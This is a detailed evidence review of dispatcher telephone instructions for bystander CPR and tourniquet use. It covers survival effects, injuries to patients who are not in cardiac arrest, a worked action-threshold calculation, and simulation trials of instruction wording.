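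Ambulance services record their response times, so researchers can adjust for these more easily than for the caller's abilities. All four studies in the table did so, although the Japanese researchers used the time from the call to the crew's arrival and then to hospital, which also depends on what happened at the scene. Gasping is harder to adjust for. *Description of Abnormal Breathing Is Associated With Improved Outcomes* (Fukushima, Panczyk and colleagues, 2017) reports that when callers described abnormal breathing, instructions came later and patients did better, so a simple analysis of those calls could make delay look beneficial.

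### Delay, and the comparison with spontaneous CPR

*Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Lewis, Stubbs and Eisenberg, 2013) is the primary source for two widely quoted delays. In King County calls from 2011, the median time from the start of the call was 75 seconds until the dispatcher recognised the arrest and 176 seconds until the first compression. The county had by then been giving telephone CPR instructions for about 30 years, so these are delays in an experienced service. Even so, the median time to the first compression was almost two minutes longer than the one-minute target that Bobrow and colleagues set in 2012.

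A bystander who already knows CPR can start before the call or during its first seconds, which is one reason to expect better survival with spontaneous CPR. Raw survival was indeed higher with spontaneous CPR in all four studies in the table. But the patients who receive it also tend to have better chances from the start. In most of the studies in Eberhard's review that reported these details, more of them collapsed in front of someone, in a public place, or with a shockable rhythm.

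Adjusting for differences between cases often removes much of the survival gap between spontaneous and instructed CPR. Among 548 patients in the Copenhagen area, 27.2% survived for a month after spontaneous CPR, compared with 16.7% after instructed CPR. After adjustment for age, sex, whether anyone saw the collapse, and the number of bystanders, the odds ratio was 1.14 (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.92). In Arizona, the adjusted estimates for the two kinds of CPR are almost identical. The exception is Japan, where a clear advantage for spontaneous CPR remained after adjustment. But in 39% of the Japanese cases counted as spontaneous, dispatchers gave instructions after the bystander had started, so that group shows the value of starting early more than the value of doing without a dispatcher.

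Training does not guarantee that a bystander continues CPR. In the Japanese fire districts, Fukushima and colleagues found that 79% of bystanders who started CPR on instructions were still giving it when the crew reached the patient, compared with 61% of those who had started before the call. In both groups, crews rated the compressions as good in fewer than 40% of the cases where CPR was still under way. Dispatchers there had no duty to stay on the line, and they gave little coaching to callers who had already begun.

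None of this is an argument against instructing callers, because a dispatcher whose caller has not started CPR can only give instructions or give none, and cannot replace the caller with a trained bystander.

### Communities before and after a programme

The first before-and-after study also came from King County. Eisenberg and colleagues (1985) compared the 20 months before telephone instruction began with the 20 months after. Bystander CPR rose from 45% of 191 patients to 56% of 255. Fifty-eight patients received CPR because of the instructions, and 12 of them left hospital alive. The researchers estimated that the programme may have saved four lives. At the 13.4% survival rate of patients without CPR, about eight of the 58 would have survived, which also gives a difference of four. That calculation has all the weaknesses of comparing instructed CPR with no CPR.

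Later studies reported larger gains. Researchers in Seoul compared 2009 and 2010 with 2011, after the city had introduced a dispatch protocol. NEJM Journal Watch reports that bystander CPR rose from 5.7% and 6.7% of cases in the first two years to 12.4%, while survival to discharge rose from 7.1% to 9.4%. The survival gain is too large for the extra CPR to explain. About six more patients in every 100 received CPR, and about two more survived. In the Korean national data, only 7.1% of patients who received instructed CPR survived to discharge, so even if CPR saved all of those survivors, treating six more patients would add less than half a survivor. Something else must have improved in Seoul as well, either the quality of CPR or the care that followed.

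Bobrow and colleagues' Arizona programme, reported in 2016, was more ambitious, combining several measures that included guideline-based training for 911 call-takers. The researchers linked hospital records to call recordings from two regional dispatch centres that, according to NEJM Journal Watch, covered nearly two-thirds of the state's population. HealthDay's *Guideline-Based Phone Program Ups Provision, Timeliness of CPR* (2016) says that telephone-directed CPR rose from 43.5% to 52.8% across 2,334 arrests. Medical News Today adds that CPR started sooner and that survival and recovery of function improved.

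In preliminary results Bobrow presented at a conference, survival to discharge rose from 8.3% to 11%. MDedge's *Telephone CPR training boosts cardiac arrest survival* gives an adjusted odds ratio of 2.25, but the raw percentages correspond to only about 1.4, so more than half of the apparent effect came from the statistical model. Dispatchers in the Arizona study were already getting CPR started in more than four in ten cases before the programme, so its result concerns better instruction and whatever else changed with it, whereas Eisenberg's study compared instructions with none.

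A before-and-after study is more convincing if it also follows places that did not adopt the change. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024), a review for ILCOR, describes one such study with 170,687 patients. Some sites adopted a comprehensive package that included a quality-improvement tool, some adopted a basic package, and some adopted neither. Survival rose in all three groups, and most with the comprehensive package. The rise at the sites that adopted neither shows how much improvement a simple before-and-after study could wrongly credit to a programme. The extra rise at the other sites is better evidence of an effect, but sites chose their own package, and those that chose the most demanding one may have been improving in other ways.

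*Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports on a North Carolina programme that combined public education with changes to emergency services. The programme aimed to improve both recognition of cardiac arrest and bystanders' first actions, but survival did not increase. This result applies to the whole package, so telephone instruction on its own could still have had an effect.

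### Video and other improvements to the instructions

Dainty and colleagues found 31 studies of ways to improve the instructions, of which 16 were simulations and only 13 used clinical data. They concluded that no single method had enough evidence for a full systematic review.

Some of the changes are simple changes of wording. In recorded calls, callers agreed to CPR more often when the dispatcher said "we are going to do CPR" than when the dispatcher asked whether they wanted to. Callers in one service started sooner after it replaced a target of 100 compressions a minute, 5 cm deep, with "push hard and fast". Bystander CPR increased after advanced dispatcher training in two before-and-after studies and decreased in a third. A new protocol in another service produced faster recognition and more CPR, but the first compression came no earlier and survival did not differ.

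Nine of the 31 studies were about video. In a Danish study of real calls, dispatchers who switched on video saw that 42% of bystanders had their hands in the wrong place, and many corrected this after further instruction. *Video-Assisted Versus Audio-Assisted Dispatcher Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Optimizing Compression Quality* (2025) pools 15 simulated trials with 1,556 participants. Video improved the rate of compressions compared with audio, but the improvement in depth could have been due to chance. Setting up video can also take time, and in one simulation the video group started compressions later and paused for longer. Dispatchers in another study warned that video could distract them.

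Only one of the nine video studies measured patient outcomes. It covered 1,720 Korean adults and found no difference in survival between video and audio instruction after adjustment or matching. *Telemedicine in cardiac arrest protocols* (Hussain and Soldera, 2025) nevertheless concludes that video significantly improves survival. Its tables include those patients and a second Korean group of 2,109. In the second group, patients whose callers had video averaged 65 years old, compared with 72 for the others. Younger patients would be expected to survive more often with either kind of instruction, so an unadjusted advantage for video is weak evidence that video improves survival. Video is useful for correcting technique, but it is still unknown whether it saves lives.

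### More CPR without more survivors

Most studies of dispatch measure process, such as how many patients received CPR and how soon, because these results can be measured sooner and with fewer patients. The randomised HeartRunner trial in the Capital Region of Denmark tested whether a better process led to better survival. Although randomised, it is only indirect evidence about telephone instruction, because it studied a phone app that sends nearby volunteers to a suspected cardiac arrest.

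In August, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported results from a trial that randomly assigned 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests to the standard response, either alone or with volunteers as well. Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, bystanders gave CPR in 86% of cases assigned volunteers and 75% of the others, and used a defibrillator in 14% and 6% respectively. Thirty-day survival was 13% with volunteers and 14% without. Where volunteers were less than three minutes away, it was 15% with them and 17% without. Neither difference in survival was statistically significant, and survival with good brain function was also similar.

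Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, noted that ambulances arrived in about seven minutes, which left the volunteers little time to make a difference. A count of patients who received CPR does not distinguish one minute of compressions from six. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If instructed CPR adds four survivors per 100 patients who receive it, as the King County figures suggest, giving CPR to 11 more patients in every 100 would add fewer than one survivor per 100. With about a thousand patients in each arm, chance alone could move survival by three percentage points in either direction.

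A volunteer app may not even increase bystander CPR or defibrillator use. ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026) reports on another app that did not significantly increase either. HeartRunner's volunteers increased both, in a region where three-quarters of patients were already receiving CPR and an ambulance was a few minutes away. Folke wants to see the same test in rural areas, where ambulances take longer to arrive and extra minutes of CPR can matter more.

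## Injuries when CPR instructions reach someone who is not in cardiac arrest

Dispatchers sometimes give CPR instructions for patients whose hearts are still beating. Researchers who traced these patients found few serious injuries, although their follow-up was incomplete. On most reasonable assumptions, the risk is low enough to justify CPR instructions even when the patient is probably not in cardiac arrest.

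### The King County study

The most careful study is *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation: risks for patients not in cardiac arrest* (White, Rogers and colleagues, 2010). It followed adults in King County, Washington, for whom dispatchers gave CPR instructions between June 2004 and January 2007, but who turned out not to be in arrest. The researchers used call recordings, dispatch and ambulance reports, hospital records and a telephone survey.

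Dispatchers began CPR instructions for 1,700 patients, of whom 938 (55%) were in cardiac arrest and 762 (45%) were not. Of the patients not in arrest, 313 received chest compressions, and the researchers could establish the full outcome for 247 of them. Among those 247, 29 (12%) had discomfort, and six (2%) had an injury that the compressions had likely or possibly caused. Five people had a fracture, and nobody had an injured internal organ.

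Six injuries in 247 patients is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. The true rate of organ injury could be as high as about 1.2%, even though none were found.

### Four more studies of unneeded compressions

Williamson, Heng and colleagues' review for ILCOR, *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest cause unintentional injury?* (2024), found five observational studies, including White's, with 1,031 patients in total. Nine patients (under 1%) had an injury or a possible complication, and another 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. Sixty-one died before leaving hospital, but none of the studies attributed a death to compressions. The reviewers graded the evidence as very low certainty.

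The review's injury rate is probably a little too low. For White's study, its table lists two broken ribs, a broken collarbone and one other injury, whereas White's abstract reports six injured patients, five of them with fractures. ABC News' *Experts Say CPR by Untrained Bystander a Good Idea* reports four fractures, three of them from compressions. The researchers may have needed to be surer of the cause for some counts than for others. White's abstract is the original source, so its higher figures are the ones to use.

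The review also divides by too many patients. It includes the 66 people whom White could not fully follow up and all 417 false positives from a study in Ishikawa, Japan, although Tanaka (2015), who led that study, reports in a Japanese summary that only 257 of them received CPR. Excluding patients who had no compressions or no outcome data leaves about 800. Using White's own count, there were 11 injuries among them, a rate of 1.4% instead of 0.9%.

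The injuries outside King County were varied and mostly minor. In Milwaukee, Haley, Lerner and colleagues (2011) found one possible injury among 72 patients, a case of rhabdomyolysis (breakdown of muscle tissue). Among 26 patients in Yokohama, one vomited blood from a small tear in the stomach lining and another had bleeding in the windpipe. The Ishikawa fire departments reported no complications.

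How thoroughly researchers looked for injuries probably affected how many they found. Only White's team telephoned patients. The others relied on records, which may miss a cracked rib that starts to hurt the next day. White's 2.4% is therefore a better working figure than the review's average.

Only one of the five studies, by Ng and colleagues in Singapore, had a comparison group. Among patients who were not in arrest, 32 of the 173 who received compressions died in the emergency department or later in hospital, compared with 13 of the 130 who did not. The review reports deaths in the emergency department and deaths later in hospital separately, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the two are combined, the death rate was 8.5 percentage points higher among patients who received compressions, a difference that chance alone would produce roughly one time in 20.

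The compressions are unlikely to have killed these patients. Hospital records showed no complications from CPR, and the diagnoses associated with death were stroke, infection and heart attack. Callers are more likely to give compressions to sicker patients, such as those with a large stroke, because people who have fainted soon wake up and object. But this is the only direct comparison available, and it cannot prove that unneeded compressions are harmless.

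### How often dispatchers are wrong

The proportion of false positives varies widely between services, partly because researchers counted different groups. The table adds three studies to White's, Ng's and Haley's. Tanaka, Nishi and colleagues (2014) reported the Ishikawa figures in *Survey of a protocol to increase appropriate implementation of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. *Increasing bystander CPR* (Orpet, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2015) covers King County again, and the Western Australian calls are those Perera and colleagues analysed.

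| Place | Patients counted | Number | Not in arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County, 2004–2007 | Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 1,700 | 45% |
| King County, 2013 | Dispatcher judged the patient unconscious and not breathing normally | 285 | 58% |
| Singapore, 2017 | Dispatcher recognised an arrest | 821 | 40% |
| Ishikawa, 2009–2011 | Dispatcher attempted CPR instructions | 2,747 | 15% |
| Western Australia, 2021 | Dispatcher coded the call as an arrest | 375 | 15% |
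| Milwaukee, 2003–2009 | Bystander gave CPR, whether instructed or not | 672 | 11% |

King County's high figures partly reflect a deliberate policy. HMP Global Learning Network's *How to Make the Most of Your Dispatch CPR Instructions* describes dispatchers there as starting CPR first and working out the rest afterwards. But the studies also included different patients. Orpet and colleagues excluded patients whom crews found to be irreversibly dead, and those already receiving CPR. In Western Australia, a quarter of the callers described the patient as dead, and nearly all of those patients were in arrest. Including such obvious cases lowers the share of false positives even if dispatchers are no better at judging the difficult ones.

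The same errors can also look negligible when a service reports them as specificity. Tanaka and colleagues report a specificity of 99.6% for their protocol, meaning that 99.6% of patients who were not in arrest received no CPR instructions. The 417 false positives were only 0.4% of the roughly 105,000 patients without an arrest whom ambulances carried, but they were 15% of the patients for whom dispatchers attempted instructions. The 15% figure is the relevant one for a dispatcher who is about to tell a caller to start compressions.

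Some false positives may not have been errors. The researchers usually relied on the ambulance crew's assessment, and Williamson and colleagues point out that a patient's heart could have stopped briefly and restarted before the crew arrived.

### The action threshold

The action threshold is the probability of a condition above which the expected benefit of an instruction exceeds its expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, *B* the benefit of compressions to a patient who is, and *H* the harm to a patient who is not, with both measured in the same unit. The expected benefit is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, so the dispatcher should give the instruction when:

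*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, and therefore:

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Putting numbers into this formula takes three assumptions:

- Compressions raise the survival of a patient in arrest by 2 percentage points, which is within the range that the registry studies suggest. *B* is then 0.02 of a life.
- Compressions injure 2.4% of patients who are not in arrest, as in White's study.
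- An injury is one twentieth as bad as a death. No study supplies this figure. It is a value judgement, equivalent to accepting up to 20 such injuries to prevent one death.

*H* is then 0.024 × 0.05 = 0.0012, and the threshold is 0.0012 / 0.0212, or about 6%. A dispatcher who thinks there is a one in ten chance of cardiac arrest should still tell the caller to start CPR.

In White's study, 55% of patients for whom dispatchers began instructions were in arrest, far above the threshold. Under these assumptions, if bystanders gave compressions to 100 patients in that proportion, about one more person would survive and about one would be injured.

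Callers are less likely to give compressions to someone who doesn't need them than to someone in cardiac arrest. After dispatchers offered instructions in Orpet's study, 79% of patients in arrest received compressions, compared with 52% of those who were not.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as above.

| Changed assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
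| Survival gain of 4 percentage points | 3% |
| Survival gain of 0.5 percentage points | 19% |
| Injury in 5% of false positives | 11% |
| Injury one fifth as bad as a death | 19% |
| All 66 patients without full follow-up in White's study were injured (23% injured overall) | 37% |
| Injury as bad as a death | 55% |

The missing follow-up therefore has a limited effect on the threshold. Even if every patient whom White's team could not fully trace had an injury, the threshold would reach 55% only if a cracked rib were considered as bad as death.

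Several pessimistic assumptions together can reverse the result. If instructions raise survival by half a percentage point, injuries occur in 5% of false positives, and each injury is one fifth as bad as a death, instructions do more good than harm only when the probability of arrest is above 67%. That threshold would be 81% if compressions caused the whole gap in deaths in the Singapore study. If CPR instructions did not improve survival at all, no probability of arrest would justify them, however rare the injuries. The survival gain is the least certain number in the calculation, and the evidence for it is observational.

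ILCOR reached a similar conclusion without calculating a threshold. *Unintentional injury by laypersons chest compressions*, its draft by Williamson, Okubo and colleagues, recommends that laypeople start CPR for a presumed arrest without worrying about causing injury. The recommendation is strong, though the draft rates the evidence as low certainty and the published review of the same five studies rates it as very low. The task force explains that it placed a higher value on possible survival than on a low risk of injury, which is the judgement that the one-twentieth weight expresses as a number.

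### Should dispatchers stop asking about breathing?

The 55% in White's study is an average over all patients. A service that wants to widen its criteria for CPR needs to know how many of the patients it would add are in cardiac arrest, and the average may not show this.

Orpet and colleagues report that over three months in 2013, dispatchers at two King County centres identified 679 patients as unconscious who were not yet receiving CPR. After asking about breathing, the dispatchers judged 285 to be breathing abnormally, of whom 121 were in arrest. They judged the other 394 to be breathing normally, of whom 14 were in arrest. If dispatchers had asked only about consciousness, they would have offered CPR instructions for all 679.

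Dropping the breathing question would have added only the 394 patients who seemed to be breathing normally. Of these, 3.6% were in arrest, which is below a 6% threshold, compared with 20% of the whole group. If all their callers had given compressions, the assumptions above imply 0.28 extra survivors and about nine injuries. Counting each injury as one twentieth of a death, the injuries amount to 0.46 deaths, so the extra instructions would have done slightly more harm than good.

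That result depends on uncertain estimates. If compressions raised survival by 4 percentage points instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 3% and the one-question rule would be the better choice. The proportion is also estimated from only 14 missed arrests, so the true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

The threshold also leaves out the time spent on the breathing question, a median of 14 seconds. Dropping the question would have started compressions sooner for the 121 patients whose arrests dispatchers recognised anyway. If that earlier start raised their survival by even 0.15 percentage points, it would make up the difference. In ILCOR's *Unintentional injury from CPR to Victims Not in Cardiac Arrest*, the task force puts far more value on starting compressions quickly than on spending longer to recognise an arrest. Orpet and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that a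 single question might not strike a favourable balance in many communities, because even rare injuries would add up if services around the world adopted it.

Once a dispatcher has decided that the breathing is abnormal, the case for giving CPR instructions is much clearer. In the Western Australian calls that dispatchers had coded as arrests, 22 of the 32 patients whose callers said "yes" to breathing were in arrest. So were seven of the 11 whose callers described gasping, and five of the nine whose callers described laboured breathing. Perera and colleagues suggest that these figures could help dispatchers remain assertive when callers resist CPR because the patient seems to be alive. The figures do not apply to every unconscious patient whose caller reports breathing, because the dispatchers in these calls had already decided that the breathing was not effective.

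### Frail patients and long waits

An average injury rate may understate the risk for old and frail patients, whose ribs break more easily. Williamson and colleagues expect injuries to become more common with age and frailty, but none of the five studies examined this group specifically.

The injuries are also likely to be more serious in older patients. *Rib fractures in the elderly*, a study of patients with blunt chest injuries, found that older patients had twice the mortality of younger ones with similar injuries. Each additional broken rib raised an older patient's mortality by 19% and the risk of pneumonia by 27%. Car crashes and falls can do more damage than chest compressions, so these figures probably overstate the danger from CPR. They are still a reason to count an injury to a frail patient as more than one twentieth of a death.

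Suppose compressions injure 10% of frail patients who are not in arrest, and each injury is one fifth as bad as a death. With a survival gain of 2 percentage points, the threshold rises to 50%. If frail patients in arrest also gain less from CPR, say 1 percentage point, it rises to 67%. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the case for starting CPR when in doubt is much weaker for a very frail person than for a healthy 50-year-old. During a call, a dispatcher can do little about this except take more care over the breathing question when care home staff phone about a resident.

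Most patients in the review received compressions for less than five minutes. In Haley's study, the ambulance arrived within six minutes in 68% of cases. Studies have found CPR injuries in 30–45% of patients who really were in cardiac arrest. Those patients receive CPR for longer, and a machine often delivers part of it. Some of the studies also use autopsies, which reveal injuries that nobody would otherwise notice.

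Unneeded compressions could therefore do more damage where an ambulance takes half an hour. If 30% of false positives were injured, the threshold would be 43%. Few people who are not in arrest would lie still for half an hour, but someone deeply unconscious after a stroke or an overdose might. A fifth of the unconscious patients in Orpet's study who were not in arrest had overdosed. A long wait may also increase the benefit of compressions to a patient who is in arrest, which would lower the threshold again. None of the studies can show which effect is larger.

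Children are another gap. Only Haley's study included them, and it had fewer than 20.

### What assertive instruction costs the caller

White and colleagues concluded that their results support an assertive programme of CPR instruction. CARES (2013) advises dispatchers to be assertive by telling callers that they need to start CPR and will have help, and by never asking whether they are willing, because it is too easy to say no.

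The five injury studies reported only harm to patients. Callers may also strain their backs, exhaust themselves, or wonder afterwards whether they hurt someone they love. In a focus group reported in *Improving an Interprofessional Shared Mental Model and Mutual Understanding*, dispatchers described callers' fear of hurting the patient as one of the stresses that affect how they respond. ILCOR's task force found no research on whether those involved find the practice acceptable, although it believed the public would accept the risk of injury.

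The person asked to give CPR is often a relative. In Ishikawa, family members were less likely than other bystanders to act on CPR instructions. Tanaka suggests one reason may be that many elderly Japanese couples are alone at home during the day. A dispatcher who makes it hard to refuse may be pressing an 80-year-old to kneel on the floor and do heavy physical work.

The threshold can include the burden on the caller, who bears it whether or not the patient is in arrest. If *C* is that burden, the condition becomes *p* > (*H* + *C*) / (*B* + *H*). If *C* is one thousandth as bad as a death, the threshold rises from 6% to about 10%. For the mix of patients in White's study, *C* would have to be about one hundredth as bad as a death before it outweighed the expected benefit. The burden seems smaller than that for most callers, though perhaps not for one with a serious heart condition. A dispatcher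 can be firm and still listen for a caller who says they physically can't do CPR, and ask whether anyone else is there.

CARES also advises dispatchers to assure callers that they won't hurt the patient. White's results, which CARES cites in support, don't justify that promise, because about one in eight of the patients followed up had discomfort and a few had broken bones. Broken ribs are common when the patient really is in cardiac arrest, and a caller who feels one give way after being told they wouldn't hurt the patient may stop compressions. It would be more accurate to tell callers that serious injury is unlikely and that they should keep going even if they feel a rib crack.

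## Simulation studies of tourniquets and instruction wording

A tourniquet is a band tightened around a limb to stop arterial bleeding. Since version 13.2, MPDS has included telephone instructions for applying one, although paramedic schools had long taught students not to use tourniquets. The main evidence behind the instructions comes from an experiment in which volunteers applied tourniquets to an artificial leg. Most stopped the simulated bleeding with a dispatcher coaching them, but the experiment had no uncoached group, so it doesn't show how many would have managed alone.

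### A dispatcher, a volunteer and an artificial leg

Scott, Olola and colleagues (2020), in *Ability of Layperson Callers to Apply a Tourniquet Following Protocol-Based Instructions*, tested 246 volunteers at four locations in Salt Lake City. They randomly assigned each person one of three tourniquets. Two were commercial models, the Combat Application Tourniquet (CAT) and the SAM XT. Volunteers had to make the third themselves from a windlass (a rod that twists the strap tight) and either a shirt or a strip of fabric.

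*New Protocol T Helps Stop the Bleed* (Fraizer, 2020) describes the procedure. The volunteer phoned a simulated 911 line and reported life-threatening bleeding from the leg. The dispatcher confirmed that the bleeding was catastrophic and read out the steps, while a researcher kept time and was not allowed to help. In the finished script, the caller puts the strap two or three inches above the wound, never over a joint, pulls it as tight as possible, fastens it, and turns the rod until all the bleeding stops.

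Of the 246 volunteers, 198 (80.5%) stopped the bleeding completely. Another 16 (6.5%) applied the tourniquet but only partly stopped the bleeding. The remaining 32 (13%) let the simulated blood loss pass 2,500 mL, at which point the "patient" died. The median time to stop the bleeding was 2 minutes 57 seconds, and the median blood loss was 1,365 mL.

Those two medians imply that the leg lost roughly 460 mL a minute, so an untreated patient would have died after about five minutes. The typical volunteer used more than half of that time. A real caller may also have to give an address and look for something to use as a strap, and more patients would die with each extra minute. In another simulation, researchers timed every step of a rescue in which the bystander finished the emergency call before looking for a tourniquet. They found that 86% of the blood loss occurred before the tourniquet touched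 the leg, including 31% during the conversation with the dispatcher.

Scott and Olola work for the IAED and Clawson is a co-author, so they were testing their own organisation's script. Their team also used early simulations to see where people went wrong and revise the wording. In *Protocol T*, Schultz (2026) compares the task to telling someone over the phone how to tie a shoe when they have never seen a laced one.

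### How much did the coaching add?

Scott and colleagues could have included an uncoached group, because leaving a volunteer without help harms nobody when the leg is artificial. Other researchers included such a group when they tested printed and recorded instructions.

Goolsby, Branting and colleagues (2015), in *Just-in-Time to Save Lives*, gave 194 people a Combat Application Tourniquet (CAT) and a manikin with an exposed leg, and read them a description of a mass-casualty event. Three-quarters of them also received a small instruction card. Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons*, ran a larger trial with 465 people at a sports stadium in Massachusetts. Participants received no help, flashcards, an audio kit that included flashcards, or a one-hour class. The table compares the results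 of both studies with those of the dispatcher study.

| Study | Help given | Volunteers | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsby and colleagues | None | 49 | 20% |
| | Instruction card | 145 | 44% |
| Goralnick and colleagues | None | 104 | 16% |
| | Flashcards | 117 | 20% |
| | Audio kit with flashcards | 122 | 23% |
| | One-hour class | 122 | 88% |
| Scott and colleagues | Live dispatcher | 246 | 80.5% |

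The gap of about 60 percentage points between 80.5% and the 16% or 20% may not be due only to the dispatcher, because the studies used different artificial legs, tourniquets and definitions of success. Printed instructions can also work much better than the stadium flashcards did. Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets*, reviewed ten simulation trials with 1,869 laypeople, not including Scott's. With the CAT, success ranged from 16% to 20% among people who had no help, and from 22% to 70% among people who had cards, manufacturers' instructions or audio. In Scott's study, 89% of the CAT group succeeded. Taken at face value, these figures put the dispatcher's advantage at about 70 percentage points over no help and about 20 over the best printed instructions.

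Trials of recorded speech give mixed evidence on whether hearing the steps helps. In the stadium trial, the audio kit group did seven percentage points better than the group without help. With groups of that size, the result is consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 17 points. More than half of the people given flashcards or audio did not use them as intended, so the trial partly measured whether people would use the materials. In a smaller trial with a simulated bleeding arm, 37 of 40 people who had audio and written instructions applied the tourniquet effectively, compared with 32 of 42 who had written instructions alone. That trial counted slowing the flow to a drip as effective. With two or three more failures in the audio group, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

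The largest gain came from a tourniquet with audiovisual instructions built into it. People applied it correctly 93% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary CAT with its manufacturer's instructions. The new device also had a different design, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the instructions.

A live dispatcher is harder to ignore than a flashcard, and can wait for the caller to finish a step or repeat one the caller has misunderstood. These are good reasons to expect a live voice to do better than a recording, but none of these trials compared the two. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Laypeople Addressing Prehospital Hemorrhage Study* did not compare them either. It enrolled 205 people in St Louis to test flashcards, an audio kit and a class, and finished in December 2023, but its results do not appear to have been published.

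Many callers who have taken a tourniquet course will still need someone to talk them through applying one, because people forget their training. Everyone in the stadium trial eventually took the class, but only 54.5% of the 303 people retested three to nine months later could still apply a tourniquet correctly. Those over 55 were the least likely to succeed.

### Commercial tourniquets, sticks and belts

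Few callers have a commercial tourniquet, so it matters whether they can make one that works. The American Red Cross' *Improvised Tourniquets for Life-Threatening Hemorrhage* (2019, updated 2022) reports that 82% of Scott's volunteers with an improvised tourniquet left the patient stable, compared with 89% with the CAT and 70% with the SAM XT. Differences that large among the three groups would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. However, if the groups were of roughly equal size, the gap between the CAT and the improvised tourniquet could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that the CAT did better than the SAM XT.

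Improvised tourniquets did much worse in a trial by McCarty, Hashmi and colleagues (2019), who tested 102 laypeople immediately after a course that taught them to use the CAT. The American Red Cross review reports that 92% applied a CAT correctly, but only 32% made a working tourniquet from a choice of gauze, a shoelace, a belt and a rod. Part of the gap between this 32% and Scott's 82% comes from McCarty's stricter rules, which allowed two minutes and required a pressure above 250 mmHg. More than half of Scott's volunteers took longer than two minutes from the start of the simulation, and their median pressure was 256 mmHg.

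The instructions may explain some of the rest. Scott's dispatchers told callers to use a windlass, whereas McCarty's volunteers had to think of it themselves, and only one of the 22 who did not succeeded. *Role of the Windlass in Improvised Tourniquet Use* (2015) compared tourniquets with and without a windlass on a manikin, using a T-shirt as the strap and chopsticks as the rod. The tourniquets failed to stop the bleeding in 79 of 80 attempts without the chopsticks and 26 of 80 with them. Two researchers made all of these attempts, so the exact rates may not hold for other people, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The rod also has to be strong. A plastic pipe broke in seven of McCarty's first ten tests, and the researchers replaced it with a heavy wooden rod.

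This evidence casts doubt on the telephone script's advice for callers who have no stick. Fraizer reports that the dispatcher tells them to pull the knot as tight as possible and hold it until help arrives. In the nearest test of that advice, healthy volunteers wrapped a surfboard leash twice around the thigh and kept pulling on the ends. This reduced the speed of blood flow behind the knee by only 44%, while pressing on the groin reduced it by 90%. The American Red Cross reviewers thought the rope tourniquet's design might have been inadequate, and the same could be true of a knotted shirt. When there is nothing to twist the strap with, firm hand pressure seems to be the better instruction.

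The evidence on belts is less consistent. Fraizer writes that a dispatcher should never suggest a clothes belt, because the stiff material will not tighten enough to compress the arteries. In one experiment with soldiers, a canvas belt stopped the pulse in 21 of 40 attempts, compared with 36 of 40 for a commercial windlass tourniquet. When McCarty's volunteers twisted a belt with a rod, it broke in 11 of 24 cases. But 48 medical students using a leather belt stopped the bleeding every time on cadavers with fluid pumping through the arteries, and they fastened the belt faster than any other device. They had just been given a hands-on demonstration, which a caller will not have had. Fraizer's "never" is too strong for the evidence, but not suggesting a belt is a sensible default over the phone.

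The Red Cross advises people to improvise a tourniquet only if they have training. Dispatchers use the MPDS script to coach untrained people, and the main evidence for this is the 82% figure in Scott's study.

### Telling a caller how hard to push

Researchers have used manikins in the same way to test the wording of CPR instructions. Current guidelines call for compressions 50 to 60 mm deep. A dispatcher can give the caller that number, but few people can judge five centimetres while pressing on a chest. *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2025 simulation study, cites earlier research in which laypeople often missed a depth given as a number.

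The Japanese simulation *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol* found that people pressed too shallowly from the start. It concludes that either "5 cm" or the plainer "push hard" may not produce the right depth, and that dispatchers may need to keep urging callers to push harder. The study was small and included few men.

An Austrian trial had already tested something close to that advice, with discouraging results. Van Tulder and colleagues (2014) divided 32 people into four groups of eight. One group heard a standard instruction to push down firmly 5 cm, and another heard it again every 20 seconds. The other two groups heard a more forceful version that stressed the importance of depth, either once or repeatedly. According to the review *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, average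 depth was 43 mm with the standard instruction, 32 mm when it was repeated, 20 mm with the forceful version and 22 mm when that was repeated. The group that heard the standard instruction once also spent 60 seconds with their hands off the chest, compared with more than two minutes in each of the other groups. With eight people in a group, a couple of frail volunteers could account for much of this. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a more insistent script works better.

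A 2023 manikin study, *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, had more success with a reworded script, which raised average compression depth from 46.7 to 53.1 mm, into the recommended range. Individual depths still varied widely. If they followed a normal distribution, only about a third of the people who heard the new script would have been within the range, with some pressing too lightly and others too hard. Volunteers also let the chest rise fully less often with the new wording (61% compared with 80%), although that difference could be due to chance. Full release lets the heart refill between compressions, so a phrase that makes people push harder should also be checked for its effect on release.

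### What an artificial leg leaves out

The scenario established for Scott's volunteers that the bleeding was dangerous, whereas real callers have to notice dangerous bleeding and describe it. In *Laypeople perception and interpretation of simulated life-threatening bleeding* (2021), researchers showed students five-second videos of actors bleeding from the thigh and analysed the answers of the 125 who had no relevant training or healthcare experience. The Stop the Bleed campaign, which trains the American public in bleeding control, recommends treating about 165 mL, half a soda can, as life-threatening. At 150 mL, most students called the bleeding minimal, mild or moderate, and on average they thought the victim had almost an hour to live.

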